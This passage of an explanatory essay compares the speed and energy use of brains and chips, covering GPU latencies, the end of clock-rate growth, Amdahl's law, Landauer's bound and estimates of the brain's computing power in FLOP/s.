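| One multiply-add | 4 | 2.2 | Jarmusch and colleagues |
| Read from L1 cache | 31 | 17 | Manjunath and Ramachandra M |
| 262,144 multiply-adds in one instruction | 128 | 70 | Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran |
| Read from L2 cache | 265 | 145 | Manjunath and Ramachandra M |
| Read from off-chip memory | 646 | 353 | Manjunath and Ramachandra M |
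| Message to a neighbouring chip, one way | 1,450 | 792 | Shen and colleagues |
| Launch of an empty program | 4,300 | 2,375 | *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* |
| Message through network cards, there and back | 29,000–44,000 | 16,000–24,300 | *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* |

The slower events in this table overlap in duration with the fastest ones in the brain. One read from an H100's off-chip memory takes almost as long as glutamate takes to cross a synapse, and starting a new program on an H100 takes longer than carbonic anhydrase takes to complete a reaction. But the full synaptic delay is at least 150 microseconds, several times longer than a round trip between GPUs through network cards.

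### Why clock rates stopped rising

Intel's 4004, the first single-chip microprocessor, ran at up to 740 kHz in 1971, according to *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues). By 2005 clock rates had reached about 4 GHz, more than 5,000 times as fast, and then stalled, according to a Wikipedia passage that jpluimers (2025) quotes in *Dennard scaling*. Some desktop chips now exceed 5 GHz, a small gain for two decades. If clock rates had kept doubling every 2.7 years, as they did on average from 1971 to 2005, they would have reached about 800 GHz by 2026. The ratio to a neuron's 200 Hz would be four billion instead of ten million.

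Some forecasts assumed that clock speeds would keep rising. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, takes its figures for 2001 to 2016 from a 2002 industry roadmap.

Clock rates stopped rising because of heat. A chip's power consumption is roughly

power = number of transistors × energy per switch × switches per second

Until the mid-2000s, each new generation of chips had transistors about 30 per cent smaller in each direction, so twice as many fitted in the same area. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage) multiplied by the square of the voltage. Both capacitance and voltage fell by about 30 per cent, so the energy fell to 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34 of its previous value. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who worked it out in the early 1970s.

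*Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* gives the arithmetic for one generation. With twice as many transistors, each using 2.8 times less energy per switch, the clock rate could rise by a factor of 1.4 without increasing power, because 2 × 1.4 ÷ 2.8 = 1. Later, the energy per switch only halved with each generation, so doubling the number of transistors meant the clock rate had to stay the same to keep power constant. Raising it by a factor of 1.4 would have increased power by 40 per cent per generation, turning a 100-watt chip into one of more than 500 watts after five generations.

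The energy savings shrank because voltages stopped falling fast enough. Shape of Code's *dennard scaling a necessary condition for moores law* (2026) names two limits: engineers struggled to get below about 1 volt, and the insulating layer in each transistor leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick. It dates the end of rising clock rates to 2007 rather than 2005. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also gives power as the main reason clock rates stopped rising, and suggests that they might even fall.

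### More work in each cycle

Transistors kept getting smaller after clock rates levelled off, and designers used the extra ones to do more work at once. NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, has 80 working cores, and the B200, from 2024, has 148. Over the same period, the L2 cache grew from 6 to 126 megabytes. The cores themselves also do more. The figures that Luo and colleagues give for the A100, from 2020, and the later H800 separate these effects:

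| | A100 | H800 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 1,410 MHz | 1,755 MHz | 1.24 times |
| Cores | 108 | 114 | 1.06 times |
| Operations per core per cycle | 2,050 | 3,780 | 1.85 times |
| Peak throughput | 312 trillion FLOP/s | 756.5 trillion FLOP/s | 2.4 times |

Throughput here means operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It is higher for shorter numbers. In Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran's tests, the B200 did about four times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

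The change since 1971 is much larger. The 4004 executed 60,000 instructions a second, so each instruction took about 12 cycles. The H800 performs about 431,000 operations per cycle. Its clock is only about 2,400 times faster than the 4004's, but it does about five million times as much per cycle, even if a 16-bit operation counts as only one 4004 instruction.

Clock rate is therefore a poor way to compare two computers, let alone a computer and a brain. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, marketing made the gigahertz "the primary measure of a computer's worth", according to KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*. Apple, whose processors had lower clock rates than Intel's, called this the "megahertz myth". A modern example is the RTX 4090, whose rated clock of 2,520 MHz is 44 per cent faster than the H800's but whose peak throughput is less than half as high.

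The result also depends on the type of arithmetic. The RTX 5080 and the H100 each take 4 cycles for a multiply-add on ordinary 32-bit numbers. On the 64-bit numbers common in scientific work, the H100 takes 8 cycles and the RTX 5080 takes 64, because each RTX 5080 core has only 2 units for 64-bit arithmetic, while each H100 core has 64.

### Waiting for memory

A faster clock does even less for a program that spends most of its time waiting for data. Suppose a program makes a series of reads from the H100's off-chip memory, each giving the location of the next, and does one multiply-add after each read. A step takes 353 nanoseconds for the read and 2.2 for the arithmetic, or 355.2 in total. If the arithmetic ran at double the clock rate and the read took as long as before, the step would take 354.1 nanoseconds, or 0.3 per cent less.

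GPUs achieve high throughput despite this delay by having many reads under way at the same time. Little's law, a rule about queues, gives the amount:

data in transit = throughput × latency

The H100's memory can deliver up to 3,350 gigabytes a second. Sustaining that rate at a latency of 353 nanoseconds requires about 1.2 megabytes to be in transit at all times, or 9 kilobytes for each of the chip's 132 cores. A program that fetched one 128-byte block at a time would receive 0.36 gigabytes a second at the same clock rate, about 1/9,000 of the maximum.

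Reducing latency can reduce throughput. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues stored data on one half of a B300 GPU instead of spreading it over both, another GPU could read a one-megabyte block 2.08 times as fast. But copying a 256-megabyte block within the chip became about 47 per cent slower, because the copy could use only part of the memory bandwidth.

Memory latency has barely improved in recent years. At their rated or recorded clock rates, a read takes about 400 nanoseconds on the A100, 353 on the H100 and 280 to 470 on the B200, depending on which half holds the data. Network switches are processors, so their latency stopped improving when processors stopped getting faster, according to an introduction to the subject also titled *Dennard scaling*.

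### Amdahl's law

Adding processors speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967, and the formula that bears his name is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

where *p* is the share of the original running time that can be divided among processors, and *n* is the number of processors.

Suppose a job needs 100 seconds on one core, and 95 of those seconds can be shared among cores while 5 must happen in order. On 148 cores, as many as a B200 has, the shared part takes 95 ÷ 148 = 0.64 seconds and the whole job takes 5.64. The job runs 17.7 times as fast as on one core, although the chip has 148 times the throughput. Doubling the speed of each core would help this job far more than doubling the number of cores. It would halve the time to 2.82 seconds, while another 148 cores would reduce it only to 5.32, and no number of cores could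 bring it below 5.

The formula leaves out the time processors spend exchanging messages, so it overstates the speedup. It also assumes a job of fixed size. In practice, people with more processors often take on bigger jobs, and if the extra work can run in parallel, *p* rises. An AI company with twice as many chips can serve twice as many users, even if no single user gets an answer sooner.

### Which rate is the speed of a chip?

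At least six rates could be called the speed of a GPU, and the right one depends on the question. The table also compares the serial rates with the brain's upper limit of about 700 dependent steps a second.

| Rate | Per second | Multiple of 700 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor switching | hundreds of billions | hundreds of millions | How fast can the smallest part act? |
| Clock cycles | 1.83 billion | 2.6 million | Which of two otherwise identical chips is faster? |
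| Dependent multiply-adds | 460 million | 650,000 | How fast is a chain of arithmetic when the data are already at hand? |
| Dependent reads from off-chip memory | 2.8 million | 4,000 | How fast is a search in which each look-up determines the next? |
| Round trips through network cards | 41,000–62,500 | 60–90 | How often can chips in different machines respond to each other? |
| 16-bit operations, all units together (H800) | 757 trillion | not a serial rate | How much work can the chip do in total? |

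Only the last rate is suitable for comparison with an estimate of the brain's total computing power. The electronic advantage in serial speed ranges from under a hundred times to several hundred thousand times, depending on where the data are and how many machines share the work. These ratios don't compare equal amounts of work, because a neuron may combine signals from thousands of synapses in one step, while a multiply-add combines three numbers.

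## Why biology is slow, and what speed costs in energy

Neurons and transistors both work by moving electric charge. Transistors move electrons through a solid, while neurons move ions (atoms that have gained or lost electrons) through water. *Team develops method for neural net computing in water* (2022), a news report on a Harvard circuit that computes with ions in liquid, notes that ions in water are slower than electrons in semiconductors. In the same electric field, an electron in pure silicon drifts about two million times as fast as a potassium ion in water.

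But to make a spike, ions only have to cross the cell's membrane, which is about 5 nanometres thick. The change in voltage then spreads along the axon. Opening and closing the channels that let the ions through takes much of a spike's millisecond, because these proteins, like those at a synapse, have to change shape, whereas in a transistor only the electrons move.

### A tenth of a volt

A spike changes the voltage across the membrane by only about 0.1 volts. Molecules at body temperature constantly jostle one another, with a typical energy of kT, Boltzmann's constant multiplied by the absolute temperature. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) gives kT as 26.7 thousandths of an electronvolt, the energy one charge gains from 26.7 millivolts. A spike therefore gives one charge less than four times the typical thermal energy.

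If a switch depended on a single charge moving across 0.1 volts, heat alone would put it in the wrong position about 2 per cent of the time. Ion channels are more reliable because each of their voltage sensors carries several charges, usually six according to *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020). The extra charges mean that a bigger piece of protein has to move. A chip running at 1 volt has a signal nearly 40 times as strong as the noise at room temperature.

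Water is one reason that cells don't use higher voltages. Onen, Emond and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nanosecond protonic programmable resistors for analog deep learning* that a weak spike is understandable because water splits into hydrogen and oxygen above 1.23 volts. One of them, Ju Li, made the stronger claim that the spike's 0.1 volts "is constrained by the stability of water" in MIT's announcement of the work, *New hardware offers faster computation for artificial intelligence, with much less energy* (Zewe, 2022).

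That can't be the whole explanation, because 0.1 volts is only a twelfth of 1.23. A cell gets its voltage by keeping different concentrations of an ion on the two sides of its membrane, and the most that one kind of ion with a single charge can supply is

voltage = 26.7 millivolts × ln(concentration ratio)

Potassium is about 30 times as concentrated inside a neuron as outside, which gives 91 millivolts. Reaching 1.23 volts would take a ratio of about 10²⁰, which no cell could maintain. So relying on concentration differences limits a cell to about a tenth of a volt, well below the limit set by water, which is itself not much above a chip's voltage.

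### An ionic device that switches in nanoseconds

Onen's team at MIT wanted to know how fast ions could move without these limits. They built a resistor for analog deep learning, in which each resistor's conductance stores one of a neural network's connection strengths. The device has three layers: palladium that holds hydrogen, a 10-nanometre layer of glass that lets protons (hydrogen ions) through, and tungsten oxide. A positive voltage pulse pushes protons through the glass into the oxide, which increases the oxide's conductance. A negative pulse pulls them out again.

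Onen and colleagues used pulses of +10 and −8.5 volts, each lasting 5 nanoseconds. A thousand positive pulses raised the conductance about twentyfold in nearly equal steps, and a thousand negative ones brought it back down.

The high voltage matters because a proton in the glass sits in a kind of trap. Hopping out takes about 0.4 electronvolts, 15 times the thermal energy at room temperature, so a proton rarely escapes by chance. An electric field lowers the barrier on one side. The team's formula for the proton current is

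current ∝ sinh(qaV / 2kTd)

where q is the proton's charge, a the length of a hop (0.56 nanometres), V the voltage and d the thickness of the glass. For small voltages, the current simply grows in proportion to V, but for large ones it grows exponentially. With 10 volts across 10 nanometres, the term in brackets is 10.8, and with a spike's 0.1 volts it would be 0.108. If the formula holds that far down, 100 times the voltage gives about 230,000 times the current.

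Better materials and smaller devices also contributed to the speedup. Onen's thesis, *Devices and Algorithms for Analog Deep Learning* (2022), describes an earlier, larger version that needed one-second pulses at 3 volts. Better tungsten oxide shortened the pulses to a millisecond at 4 volts. Smaller devices and the much stronger field then shortened them to nanoseconds.

The device survives 10 volts only because the pulses are so short. It became unstable with pulses longer than 40 nanoseconds and failed at 90, probably because hydrogen bubbles formed inside. The thesis also reports that only 115 of the 246 measured devices worked. A follow-up, *Dynamics of PSG-Based Nanosecond Protonic Programmable Resistors for Analog Deep Learning* (Onen, Li and colleagues, 2022), recorded the current during the pulses and confirmed that the conductance changes within nanoseconds, with no slow settling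 afterwards. The slowest step was the protons' passage from the glass into the oxide.

How much faster is this than a synapse? The paper says at least 10,000 times, and MIT's announcement says about a million. Dividing a spike's millisecond by 5 nanoseconds gives 200,000. All three compare the device with the time a synapse takes to pass on a signal, but the device does something else, which is to change a stored connection strength. In the brain, a lasting change of that kind takes minutes to hours, so on a like-for-like comparison the device's lead would be far greater. (The MIT team checked that it kept its settings for about 100 seconds, so the "lasting" part is less certain.)

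The experiment shows that ionic devices don't have to be slow, but it doesn't show that a brain could be faster, because the device uses the lightest ion, replaces water with glass and needs 100 times the voltage of a spike. Other groups have built ionic devices that use water. *Brain-inspired computing with fluidic iontronic nanochannels* (Kamsma, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes one that imitates the short-term changes in a synapse's strength. The researchers wanted to compute in the brain's own medium.

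Each pulse in the MIT device uses about 2.5 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), compared with about 10 at a human synapse. Nearly all of the pulse's energy is used to charge the device, and this charging energy grows with the square of the voltage. At 0.1 volts, charging would take one ten-thousandth of the energy, but hardly any protons would move.

### Landauer's bound

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computing. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces heat. A bit that could have been 0 or 1 becomes definitely 0, so the memory has fewer possible states than before, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to become more disordered to make up for it. The least heat that this can release is

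E = kT ln 2

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature (310 kelvin). Computing that never erases information could in principle use less energy, though probably only by running slowly.

Brains and chips both use far more than this. The table uses the bound at body temperature for the brain and at room temperature for chips.

| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's bound | Source |
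|---|---|---|---|
| One spike in a cortical neuron | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7.8 billion | *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* |
| One signal across a synapse | 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.4 million | *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) |
| One transistor switching | 10⁻¹⁷ | 3,500 | *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) |
| One 16-bit operation on an H100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 240 million | worked from *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* |

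A transistor comes closest, but it also does the least. An arithmetic operation needs thousands of transistors and the wires between them, while one spike sends a signal to thousands of synapses.

Landauer's bound does not explain why the brain is slow. *Does a label survive the loop?* calculates that 20 watts, roughly the brain's power, would be enough to rewrite 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each synapse held one bit, the brain could rewrite all of them at least 7 million times a second, whereas an average neuron fires about once a second or less. The paper also gives a quantum limit on how quickly anything with energy kT can change state, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and a spike takes about 25 billion times as long.

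*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) claims that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum. The figure assumes that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and that each one erases 128 bits, as if neurons did high-precision arithmetic. At 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, that would be about 62,000 operations per event. Nobody has observed anything like this in a synapse. The estimate mainly shows how much the ratio to the Landauer minimum depends on what counts as an operation.

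### The power needed to run faster

Practical energy costs matter more than Landauer's bound. As with switching transistors, the power needed is the energy of each event multiplied by the number of events per second. Suppose that a computer spends 1 picojoule (10⁻¹² joules) on each synaptic event. This is close to what an H100 uses for one 16-bit operation at its peak rate, since it draws 700 watts and does about 990 trillion a second. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses that each pass one signal a second would then need

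10¹⁴ × 10⁻¹² J = 100 watts

Running the machine a million times faster would need 100 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces. If every synapse instead ran at 1 GHz, it would need 100 gigawatts, about 8 per cent of the generating capacity of the United States.

These figures leave out the energy a real machine uses to fetch each synapse's strength from memory and send spikes between chips. Working brain simulators use far more than a picojoule per synaptic event.

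The calculation also shows that faster thinking need not use more energy. Simulating a year of brain activity in real time at 100 watts uses about 880 kilowatt-hours. A simulation running a million times faster at 100 megawatts uses the same amount of energy in 32 seconds. The faster simulation does need more hardware, more power and faster heat removal. In practice, the energy per event usually rises too, because faster switching tends to need a higher voltage.

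If a 1.3-kilogram biological brain ran a million times faster and its neurons used the same energy per spike as they do now, it would produce 20 megawatts of heat and reach boiling point in about 20 milliseconds.

### The size of a fast machine

Signals also take time to cross a brain or a machine. A nerve spike travelling at 100 metres a second covers 10 centimetres in a millisecond. Light in a vacuum covers the same distance in a third of a nanosecond, and signals in wires and optical fibre are somewhat slower than that.

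This advantage shrinks as the machine gets bigger. In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one person proposed giving every connection in a neural network its own arithmetic unit, so that the network could run about a million times faster than a brain. Another objected that 10¹⁵ such units would cover about 2 square kilometres of silicon. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a single clock signal couldn't synchronize the whole machine at much more than 300 kHz, or half that if each tick had to wait for a return signal.

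The first commenter answered that modern chips don't rely on a single clock. Thousands of chips could each run at full speed, with each group of chips handling one layer of the network and passing its results to the next. This design removes the limit on clock rate, but any step that needs a result from the far side of the machine must still wait for the signal to arrive. Even so, light would cross this kilometre-wide machine 300 times in the time a spike takes to cross a brain once.

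Running a copy of a brain faster produces more heat, but keeping its fastest signals in proportion requires a smaller machine. At a million times the brain's speed, a message would have to cross the machine in a nanosecond, so the machine could be at most 30 centimetres across, the distance light travels in that time. A sphere that size holds 14 litres and would have to shed 100 megawatts of heat, or about 7,000 watts per cubic centimetre. An H100's silicon produces roughly 900 watts per cubic centimetre, assuming the chip is 0.8 millimetres thick, and it needs a large cooler. At a thousand times the brain's speed, the machine could be 300 metres across and would use only 100 kilowatts, so cooling it would be easy by comparison. An artificial mind that didn't copy the brain's layout might need fewer long-distance messages.

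### Is the brain underclocked?

Some people who defend the argument from hertz treat clock speed as a stand-in for power density. In their view, the brain is "underclocked" because biology can't deliver enough fuel or remove enough heat to run it faster, while chips already operate close to their physical limits. They conclude that an AI with algorithms as good as the brain's should be able to run them much faster. They estimate that power density differs by a factor of about 10,000. That is the right order of magnitude, since the brain produces about 0.017 watts per cubic centimetre and an H100's silicon produces about 50,000 times as much, before counting its memory and cooling.

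The brain's energy budget seems to limit its average firing rate, as Lennie's calculations suggested. *Energetics of the brain and AI* estimates the maximum average at 3.1 spikes a second, a little higher than Lennie's estimate. At its figure of 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike, 86 billion neurons firing 100 times a second would use 860 watts, enough to heat the brain by about 10 °C a minute without extra cooling. Yet individual cells can fire much faster than the average, and fast-spiking neurons can exceed 300 spikes a second in short bursts.

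But limits on power explain how often neurons fire much better than how long each step takes. Even with unlimited fuel and perfect cooling, a signal would need a fraction of a millisecond to cross a synapse, because the proteins would work no faster. Energy explains even less about why learning is slow. According to *Information thermodynamics* (2024), the chemical signalling behind changes in synapses uses only about 4 to 11 per cent as much energy as synaptic transmission at low firing rates.

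Critics also object to the word "underclocked" because it suggests a fault. If the aim is to get the most computing out of 20 watts, a huge number of slow parts may be the best design. Comparing power density also leaves out how much useful work each device gets from its energy. *More than MACs* (2025) puts the brain at 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations a second per watt, and finds that most of 170 AI accelerators fall below even the lower figure. An H100 peaks at about 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt. If one of those operations does the work of one synaptic event, the chip's 50,000-fold advantage in power density becomes a 2,000- to 20,000-fold advantage in operations per cubic centimetre. That is still a large advantage in throughput, but a dense chip can spend much of its time waiting for data from elsewhere.

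### Stiefel and Coggan's energy limit

The neuroscientists Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, draw the opposite conclusion from the brain's efficiency. They argue that an artificial superintelligence is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, because on present kinds of hardware it would need more power than any country produces. They estimate the power as

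E = E(brain) × f × G × s

where E(brain) is the brain's 12 watts, f is how many times less efficient computers are, G is the number of human brains to match, and s is how far the machine must surpass them. They set s at 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

Nearly everything depends on f, which Stiefel and Coggan take from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer used 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. At that scale, simulating a human brain would take 2.7 gigawatts. Stiefel and Coggan say this makes the brain 900 million times more efficient, then multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than real time, which gives an f of 2.7 × 10¹³. Surpassing one person would then take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, and surpassing all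 8 billion people would take 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts. By comparison, the United States can generate about 1.2 × 10¹² watts.

The arithmetic is wrong, because 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 225 million, not 900 million. Correcting it lowers the estimate for one person to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, still 200 times US capacity. The estimate also depends heavily on its assumptions. A preprint of the same argument, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), gave a range of 10¹³ to 7.8 × 10²² watts, about 100 times lower at both ends. It assumed that the machine had to match only 8 million people, and its lower figure assumed that an emulation could use a thousandth of the power by copying what neurons do without all their biological detail. The preprint also overstated the simulation's slowness by a factor of ten. With the thousandfold reduction and both errors corrected, surpassing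 one person would take about 2.4 × 10¹¹ watts, a fifth of US capacity.

A more basic objection is that f measures the resources needed to simulate biology in detail, which may have little to do with those needed for thinking. Simulating the physics of every transistor in a pocket calculator would take vastly more energy than adding two numbers. *Energetics of the brain and AI* reports that a detailed model of a neuron's ion currents needs about 1,200 floating-point operations, while a simpler model, which may produce the right behaviour, needs 13.

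Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this reply. They accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must carry out the same amount of computation, and they rule out clever programming as a shortcut. They also don't count success at limited tasks, such as writing text, as evidence of human-level intelligence. These requirements protect the argument from most of what AI systems have achieved, but they also assume the point in dispute. If a brain's work is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* supposes, one H100 has enough raw throughput and draws 700 watts, about 100 billion times less power than the corrected Blue Brain figure implies for simulating one human brain in real time.

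The argument is stronger against very large artificial minds than against fast ones. Even at 700 watts per brain, matching all 8 billion people would take 5.6 × 10¹² watts, nearly five times US capacity. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* similarly argues that physics allows an affordable device with the brain's computing power, but that going far beyond human performance on conventional computers would take a great deal of energy. The amount depends on how efficient chips become. *More than MACs* suggests that the gap in energy per operation could close within a decade. At 20 watts per brain, matching everyone alive would take about 13 per cent of US capacity.

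## Counting the brain's operations

The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a brain's work is only an estimate. Nobody can measure it directly, because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. Most people who estimate it multiply three other numbers:

capacity = units × events per second in each unit × operations per event

Estimates of the brain's operations usually start from the number of synapses, which anatomists can count, and the rate at which spikes arrive at them, which physiologists can record. They also require a judgment about how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the job of one spike arriving at a synapse, and most of the serious disagreement is about that judgment.

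Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. This number may be higher than the minimum needed. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge with only one existing bridge to study. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

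### From synapses to FLOP/s

Carlsmith puts the brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each synaptic event, meaning the delivery of one spike through one synapse. The lowest and highest values give

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The allowance of 1 FLOP comes from the simplest account of what a synapse does. An arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can model this with one addition, which needn't be very precise. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, while most of the estimates Carlsmith collected put the information in a synapse's strength at about 5 bits or less. He guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

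The allowance of 100 is much looser. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs for the rise and fall of the current at a synapse over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith added a margin for whatever else the simple account leaves out. Carlsmith says his low and high values are "neither principled nor fully independent". So the range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ covers the models he finds plausible, with no statistical confidence level.

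The firing rate affects the answer as much as the choice between 1 and 100 FLOPs. At 100 spikes a second, the same two sums would give 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹. Bostrom's 1998 estimate used that rate, and multiplying his figures gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. With Carlsmith's rates, Bostrom's figures give 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵. If one of Bostrom's operations counts as one FLOP, this correction reduces the hardware needed from about 250 H100s to between 0.25 and 2.5.

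Other early estimates have the same weakness. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 10¹⁶ operations a second. Ten years later Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10¹⁶. Carlsmith found such estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10¹⁷, and noted that they differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates. Because they all use the same method, their rough agreement is little evidence that the method is right.

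Estimates from 2025 are even further apart. At 20 watts, the figure in *More than MACs* comes to between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, which is within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. The total in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* is at least 9,000 times as high.

One way to check these numbers without counting synapses is to take a part of the brain whose function engineers can already reproduce, find out how much computing that requires, and scale up. Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He estimated that a computer would need 10⁹ calculations a second to match the retina and 10¹⁴ to match the whole brain. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler compared several deep-learning systems with the brain functions they resemble and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably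 be enough to match the brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight than his own, because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain and nobody is sure of everything the visual cortex does. But these estimates don't depend on a guess about FLOPs per spike, and they fall in the middle of his range.

### Counting by spike or by time step

Carlsmith's range also depends on what the computer does while a synapse is idle. At one spike a second, a synapse spends nearly all its time waiting. A program can ignore it until a spike arrives, much as an accountant updates a balance only when a payment comes in. Or the program can update every synapse at every time step, whether or not anything has happened. With steps of 1 millisecond, that means

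10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 1,000 steps a second = 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second

Even at one FLOP per update, the low end of this range equals the high end of Carlsmith's. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds would raise the range another tenfold. These differences come entirely from how the operations are counted.

Carlsmith counts by spike, on the assumption that a synapse's strength stays fixed until the next spike arrives. If that is wrong, he says, the computation required could rise by a few powers of ten. But counting by spike still works for some kinds of change between spikes. Suppose the current left by a spike fades exponentially, with a time constant τ. When the next spike arrives after a time t, the program can multiply the old current by e^(−t/τ) to get what remains, without calculating the steps in between. It must update at every step only if the synapse changes between spikes in a way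 no simple formula captures, or if the neuron needs the value of the current all the time.

A program can also use both methods. A 2009 simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, which Carlsmith cites, updated neurons at every time step and synapses only when spikes reached them.

This mixed approach makes neurons more important to the total than their numbers suggest. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons. But if each neuron has to be updated 1,000 times a second to determine whether it fires, and each synapse receives at most one spike a second, the numbers of neuron and synapse updates are similar. The total then depends on how complicated each neuron update is.

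### How much work one neuron does

Carlsmith compares models of a neuron that differ enormously in detail. The last column compares each with an H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Model | Time step | FLOPs per step | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit | 10 milliseconds | 1 | 100 | 10¹³ | 0.01 |
| Izhikevich | 1 millisecond | 13 | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ | about 1 |
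| Hodgkin-Huxley | 0.1 milliseconds | 120 | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ | about 100 |
| Deep network imitating a pyramidal cell | 1 millisecond | about 20 million | about 20 billion | about 2 × 10²¹ | about 2 million |

Artificial neural networks use the simple unit, which adds up its inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive. The Izhikevich model's two equations can reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model tracks the currents through different ion channels. All three treat the cell as a single point and ignore the shape of its dendrites.

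Simple models predict real neurons fairly well in some experiments. In one that Carlsmith cites, a model not much more complicated than the simple unit predicted about 60 per cent of a pyramidal cell's spikes and 82 per cent of an inhibitory cell's. However, the experimenters injected current straight into the cell body, so the test skipped any processing in the dendrites. It is also unclear how good a prediction needs to be, because the missed spikes might be either noise or the ones that matter. Carlsmith judges that Hodgkin-Huxley models of every neuron would be more than enough, and he believes that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

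The last row of the table is the best evidence that he is wrong. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from its synaptic inputs. They needed a network seven layers deep to predict it accurately to the millisecond. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which respond to glutamate but let current through only if the cell's voltage has already risen. When they removed these receptors from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

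Carlsmith found this suggestive but gave it limited weight. The work was new and unpublished when he wrote, and Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought that a smaller network might be enough. More importantly, he argued that the amount of computation needed to predict a system doesn't measure how much the system itself computes. Forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, but that doesn't mean a hurricane could do the supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test that would avoid this problem by trying to teach a single living neuron a task that the seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that one neuron can do far more than the simple models allow.

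Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, had reached a similar total five years earlier by a different route. In a blog post comparing the brain with deep learning, he argued that older estimates treat dendrites as passive cables when they can produce spikes of their own. He saw a single neuron as something like a whole convolutional network, the type of network common in image recognition. His calculation was

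8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (250 × 5) ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

The 200 is his figure for the average firing rate. The first bracket stands for 10,000 synapses at each of five recent moments, and the second for 250 dendrite branches at each of five recent moments. He regarded the result as a lower bound because it leaves out the proteins and genes inside the cell.

The main objection is that Dettmers multiplied numbers that he should have added. His formula counts a calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could process the synapses first, then combine the results branch by branch. It also wouldn't need to compare five past moments at the synapse with five at the branch, because it could keep a running record. Removing the factors for branches and past moments leaves 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × 10,000, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷.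 Replacing 200 with 0.1 to 1 spike a second lowers the total to between 8.6 × 10¹³ and 8.6 × 10¹⁴. Nearly all of the gap between Dettmers's and Carlsmith's estimates comes from the firing rate and the multiplication, and very little from the discovery that dendrites can spike.

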